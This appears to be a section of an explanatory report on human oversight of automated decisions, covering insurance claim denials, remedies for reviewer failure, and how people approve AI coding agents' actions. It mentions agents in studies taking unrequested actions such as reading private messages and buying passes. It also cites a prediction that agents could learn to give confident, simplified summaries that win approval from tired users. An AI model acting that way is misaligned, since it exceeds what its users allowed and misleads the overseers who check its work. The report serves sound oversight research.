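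Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple sorting tool that helped it pay routine claims faster, and that patients had already received their treatment. The tool may have been right in most cases, since a computer can easily check whether two codes match. But the doctors could not have found the exceptions, such as a patient whose medical history justified an unusual test.

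A doctor signed every denial and presumably could have refused, so this process would satisfy a rule that requires only a human with an override. It would almost certainly fail the European standard of meaningful involvement, if that standard applied, because nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds and the signature added no information to the program's result.

A minimum review time would be easy to enforce, but a doctor could wait a minute and still look only at the codes. A California law in force since January 2025 requires a qualified professional to decide whether care is medically necessary, and to consider the patient's history and the treating doctor's recommendation. Regulators can check compliance against records of which files a reviewer opened. If an insurer thinks such a review is wasteful for simple claims, it could ask lawmakers to allow automatic denials with an easy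 appeal, so that patients would at least know no doctor had considered their case.

### Whether oversight rules do more harm than good

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that most rely on oversight that people cannot reliably provide. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require that officials be able to depart from its advice, and others require meaningful human involvement. Green argues that these rules can make matters worse by making a program seem legitimate without making it safer. An agency can defend a flawed or controversial program by pointing to the official who has the final say, and the vendor can blame that official when the program fails.

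Green proposes that an agency should have to show that using an algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the kind of oversight it plans. The public or its representatives would review this justification before the agency could use the algorithm. The proposal would put the burden on the institution instead of the individual official, but it would also be slow and costly. Experiments done beforehand might not predict how officials behave after a year with the algorithm.

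Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers often require a human without deciding what that person is for. The table applies some of the jobs they identify to the Cigna doctors.

| Job | Purpose | Could the doctors do it in 1.2 seconds? |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Catch the system's mistakes | No |
| Justification | Make the decision acceptable by giving reasons for it | No, they had not read the file |
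| Dignity | Treat the affected person as an individual | No |
| Accountability | Give someone responsibility for the decision | In name only |
| Friction | Slow the system down | Barely |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | No, they did not speak to the patients |

These jobs can conflict, because someone employed to correct errors needs time and information, while someone who is there only to take responsibility needs neither and so costs less. Crootof, Kaminski and Price therefore want the law to state what the person's job is and to regulate the whole system of people and machines they work in. In Tempe, such a rule could have covered both the employee's actions and Uber's decision to give one employee the work of two.

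Defenders of oversight rules can accept much of this criticism and still want to keep the rules. Green's evidence is mainly about correcting errors, but a person refused a loan may also want someone to hear their objection and explain the decision. A reviewer can do that even if they miss many of the system's mistakes. People also sometimes correct errors well, as the call workers in Allegheny County did when the program's scores were too low. Finally, legal rules give courts something to enforce. Without Article 22, the applicant in the SCHUFA case could not have argued that the agency's score was an unlawful automated decision.

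These arguments support a right to human review but do not justify treating a reviewer's presence as proof that a system is safe. Gaube and colleagues suggest adding people who monitor results across many cases and can have the system changed, and others who enforce legal duties. An insurer's compliance officer, unlike a doctor signing one batch, could see that doctors had denied 300,000 claims in 100 hours.

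## Which designs make an override usable

Many people who failed to correct a system had little chance of doing so. The reviewers of Lavender's targets and Cigna's doctors, for example, reportedly spent only seconds on each case. Their failures don't show that people would also fail under a better arrangement. Six remedies have some support from theory or experiment: judging the case before seeing the system's answer, independent evidence, more time, selective review, planted errors and protection from penalties. Few researchers have tested these remedies in real workplaces, and all of them have drawbacks.

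### Keeping the reviewer's judgement independent

When people judge a case before seeing the system's answer, that answer cannot anchor their first judgment, but in the mock trials most of the benefit disappeared once they saw the wrong rating. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this method for supervising AI agents, partly because it leaves a record of the reviewer's first judgment. An auditor could use that record to check whether reviewers' answers get better or worse after they see the system's.

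However, the reviewer has to do the whole task, which uses up much of the time that automation saves. A hospital might therefore use the method only for a random sample of patients or for decisions that are hard to reverse. The method also works badly when the system proposes something the reviewer would never have thought of, as a coding agent often does.

Reviewers also need evidence beyond what the system selected for them, such as the family records that the call workers in Allegheny County could open. People who supervise AI agents often see much less. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to the trouble in 105 of them. In 31 reports, the approval request was uninformative because it showed the command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a script called "setup.py"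 looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. A more useful request would list the files that the script would change or delete.

Extra evidence helps only people who read and understand it. Many workers in the emissions experiment apparently did not read the summary of the rules or did not understand it. Reading each additional document also leaves less time for the next case.

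### More time for fewer cases

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that an AI had graded, less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they focused on borderline grades or on mistakes the AI was likely to make.

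An organisation can give reviewers more time by hiring more of them, accepting delays or sending them fewer cases. If it sends only the cases in which the system is uncertain, reviewers can spend longer on those most likely to be wrong. Suppose a triage program makes 100 errors in 1,000 rankings, and a nurse who hurries through all 1,000 corrects 30 of them. If the program instead sends only its 200 least certain rankings, and these contain 70 errors, a nurse who corrects 60 per cent of the errors fixes 42. The nurse also sees fewer correct rankings and so has fewer to change by mistake, which makes it easier to pass the break-even point. But nobody checks the rankings that contain the other 30 errors.

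How much human review a system needs depends on how well its stated confidence predicts its mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed human review of 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent. Presumably the second was better at identifying its own errors.

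Selective review misses mistakes that a system makes with high confidence. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a classifier that labels the software tools available to an AI agent by what they can do, such as spend money or delete files. When Yan simulated a ban on one kind of action, the classifier let through 14 per cent of the tools it should have blocked. Sending its low-confidence labels to a person reduced this to 11 per cent, but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4 to 7 per cent. An organisation that relies on selective review should therefore also check a random sample of the high-confidence cases to find out what it is missing.

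### Planting known errors

When real errors are rare, an organisation can keep reviewers alert by planting artificial ones. Airport security does this with threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training, and that planted targets helped people to find rare ones.

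Threat image projection needs convincing fake images. Many countries require the method at airports, but Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, note that some projected images look unrealistic, which could make the tests less effective. Screeners might learn to recognise the fakes instead of the weapons.

Planted errors also measure how well reviewers do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) notes that clinical laboratories face sanctions unless they analyse, alongside patient samples, test samples whose results are known but not disclosed to them. According to the paper, no comparable public test is known for the people at AI companies who review what automated monitors flag or miss.

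Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend including correct cases in tests that plant errors for reviewers to catch, because a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The tests also need to be large. If a reviewer catches 50 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be between 40 and 60 per cent. A good score is weak evidence that the reviewer would catch kinds of error that the organisation did not plant.

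Testing reviewers with planted errors makes them spend time on cases that don't matter, and the organisation must make sure that the errors never cause harm. A hospital could invent a patient for the test, but it should not give a real patient a wrong ranking and hope that the nurse notices. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to do well on the measure instead of the job. They suggest responding to a missed test with a break, a change of task or retraining.

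### Protecting people who disagree

Some workplaces make overriding the system harder than agreeing with it. In Catalonia and Allegheny County, for example, an override requires a second person's approval, so a reviewer with doubts can avoid the extra step by accepting the system's answer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing productivity targets that reward fast approval and assigning oversight to people who do not benefit when the AI's output is approved.

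Little direct evidence supports this remedy. The survey of triage nurses in Shanghai did not measure whether freedom from blame led them to correct more errors. Protection from blame could also encourage bad overrides, like those most of the bail judges made.

An organisation could reduce this risk by promising not to punish a reviewer for an honest decision with a stated reason, while still measuring results and restricting overrides that do more harm than good. It could also ask reviewers to explain a random sample of all their decisions, so that disagreeing with the system doesn't require more paperwork than agreeing.

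### Fewer options for the operator

Designers can also remove dangerous choices. *Don't blame me* tested this with 274 people who each supervised a simulated delivery drone on ten short flights. Thirty seconds into each flight, the drone met a problem such as high wind, a failed propeller or an obstacle, and a sound signalled that the participant would have to take over. Ten seconds later, the video disappeared and six actions appeared, including flying higher and landing immediately. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

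In each of the first nine flights, only one action would save the drone. A simulated AI greyed out wrong actions, leaving participants with one, two, four or six to choose from, depending on their group. It never removed the right action, so people with a single option only had to accept it. On the tenth flight, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they felt.

| Selectable actions | Accuracy in the first nine flights | Felt responsibility after the final crash |
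|---|---|---|
| One | Higher than in every other group | Lower than in every other group |
| Two, four or six | No significant difference between these groups | No significant difference between these groups |

People with one option also decided faster. Reducing the options from six to two did not significantly improve accuracy. The regression estimates in *Give Me a Choice* (2024), a fuller report of the experiment, imply that on the ninth flight participants chose correctly about 60 per cent of the time whether they had two, four or six options. Guessing between two options would have been right half the time. The AI removed the least suitable actions first, so it may mostly have removed actions people would have rejected anyway and left the most tempting wrong one.

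These results show a trade-off between safety and the operator's feeling of responsibility. Leaving only the AI's choice made the flights safer, but the operator had nothing to decide and felt less responsible. Operators who had a second option still felt responsible, but the gain in safety was lost. Although participants with one option felt less responsible themselves, they did not hold the AI's developer any more responsible than the other participants did.

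*Don't blame me* rejects pseudo-choices as a basis for responsibility. A pseudo-choice is an obviously useless second option that a designer might add so that operators feel responsible again without being able to cause a crash. The option to reject every action was already close to a pseudo-choice because it could not save the drone, and participants used it in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions.

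Feeling responsible is also different from deserving blame. Nobody could have prevented the final crash, yet participants with six options felt more responsible for it than those with one. Operators who have a choice may therefore accept blame for accidents they could not have prevented.

The dilemma is especially sharp here because the AI was always right. If the only action it left available had sometimes been wrong, participants would have needed the other actions to save the drone, and a real choice could have made the flights safer. The participants also had little or no experience with the task, and trained drone pilots might do much better than 60 per cent.

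Someone other than the operator could be responsible for the system. A person who has tested it, decided where it may fly and accepted responsibility for its failures can answer for a crash even if nobody chose the drone's last manoeuvre. This only works if that person has the power to ground the drones when the tests go badly.

### Approving what AI agents do

The same problem arises whenever an AI agent asks permission to run a command or change a file. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because of how these agents are designed. Users have to pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is correct and safe. Agents produce plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and ask for approval when they need it, whether or not the user has followed the work. As users' attention fades, each new request becomes harder to judge.

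They add that training could make this worse. If developers treat approval as a sign of success, agents may learn to produce confident, simplified summaries that tired users accept. They predict this but do not show that it has happened.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses them. Most requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone does not prove that users are careless.

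Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each person's session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
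|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Blocking every command that either the tester or the check objected to would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, so the testers added almost nothing as a second safeguard.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because it was making the automated check the default. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users might be more careful. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a check that also blocked many safe commands would have scored just as well. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

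People also seem to become more lenient over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes proposed by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent, and the number of comments per review fell by 22 per cent. Approval of changes written by people fell in the same projects.

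Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely reason that approvals rose and comments fell, but they had no measure of the code's quality, and better code would have the same effect. The typical delay before a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because work was piling up, so a long delay is not evidence of careful reading.

Experienced users may also supervise differently. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. Some of them may be on the loop rather than in it, watching the agent's work and interrupting when necessary.

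Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. Of these, 47.7 per cent said they read the requests carefully, 20.6 per cent said they approve by default, and 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". These answers are self-reported, and the experiment with dangerous commands suggests that people may overstate how careful they are.

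Users still pay some attention, however. In the survey, 76.6 per cent said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. Users of Anthropic's agent reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. People may pay more attention to one large decision than to hundreds of small ones, but they may also reject plans simply because they want something different.

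Salerno and colleagues recommend making important actions stand out and showing whether the user can reverse them. They also warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a unit of work and then show all its changes together. This reduces interruptions and makes related changes easier to judge, but it is safe only if the user can still undo every change in the batch.

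### Alternatives to deciding case by case

People can set limits in advance instead of judging each action. Yan compared this with two other arrangements in a study where 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

| Arrangement | Average requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
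|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| An AI model clears some actions and sends the rest to the person | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The rules did badly because people mostly avoided deciding. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent asked about unrequested actions, they approved two-thirds of them. The few "never" rules blocked all 31 unrequested actions they covered.

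The results for the AI model are also evidence against the idea that fewer approval requests make people more discerning. The model sent every unrequested action to the participants, who blocked slightly fewer of these actions than people who had to approve everything. But blocking an unrequested action did not always prevent harm, since most participants were happy for the agent to call the airport to confirm a flight without being asked. Yan also recruited some of the people in the rules group later, so the assignment was not fully random.

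Fixed limits suit actions that are dangerous, easy to describe and almost never wanted, such as launching a nuclear weapon or publishing a company's passwords. They suit file deletion less well, because deleting a file can be the purpose of a task or a disastrous mistake. An employer or a legislature may have to set the limits, since individual users tend to postpone the decision.

Audits examine results after the system has acted. They work best for large numbers of similar decisions that people can reverse or compensate for, such as loans and retail discounts. They can reveal patterns that are not visible in any single case, but they come too late to prevent irreversible harm to the people affected by the decisions under review.

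Auditing can also be dull. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing an AI assistant's conversations with students. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their feedback changed anything. A new interface that let them filter conversations and share them with colleagues made the work more interesting, but they still doubted that their reviews mattered. An organisation could address that doubt by acting on auditors' findings and telling the auditors what changed.

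Suspending a system is an option when its tasks can wait or people can do them by hand for a while. A hospital can switch off a triage program if its nurses can still rank patients. Suspension is less useful when the harm is already done, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work for agents that take irreversible actions.

The people who take over also need to have kept their skills. Gan and Gan simulated two organisations that used automated checkers to catch errors. While the checkers worked, the organisation with the better one caught 99.3 per cent of errors and the other caught 86.8 per cent. But the first organisation had stopped giving its staff routine practice, and when the checkers failed, its staff caught only 21.5 per cent of errors, compared with 75.0 per cent at the other organisation.

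Some regulators require regular practice for this reason. An American reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence, and an airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. A hospital could likewise have nurses rank some patients without the program, although it would lose some of the program's benefit at those times.

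The last alternative is to remove the override and make the manufacturer liable, as the UK's Automated Vehicles Act partly does for cars that drive themselves. This suits tasks in which a person cannot react in time, such as emergency braking, if the manufacturer can test the system thoroughly and the system can reach a safe state by itself.

Removing the override suits triage less well, because a nurse may notice something that the program has no data on. Injured people also need an identifiable maker that can afford to compensate them. Removing the override does not by itself transfer liability. A company can replace its users' approval with an automated check while its contract still makes them bear the losses from decisions they no longer control.
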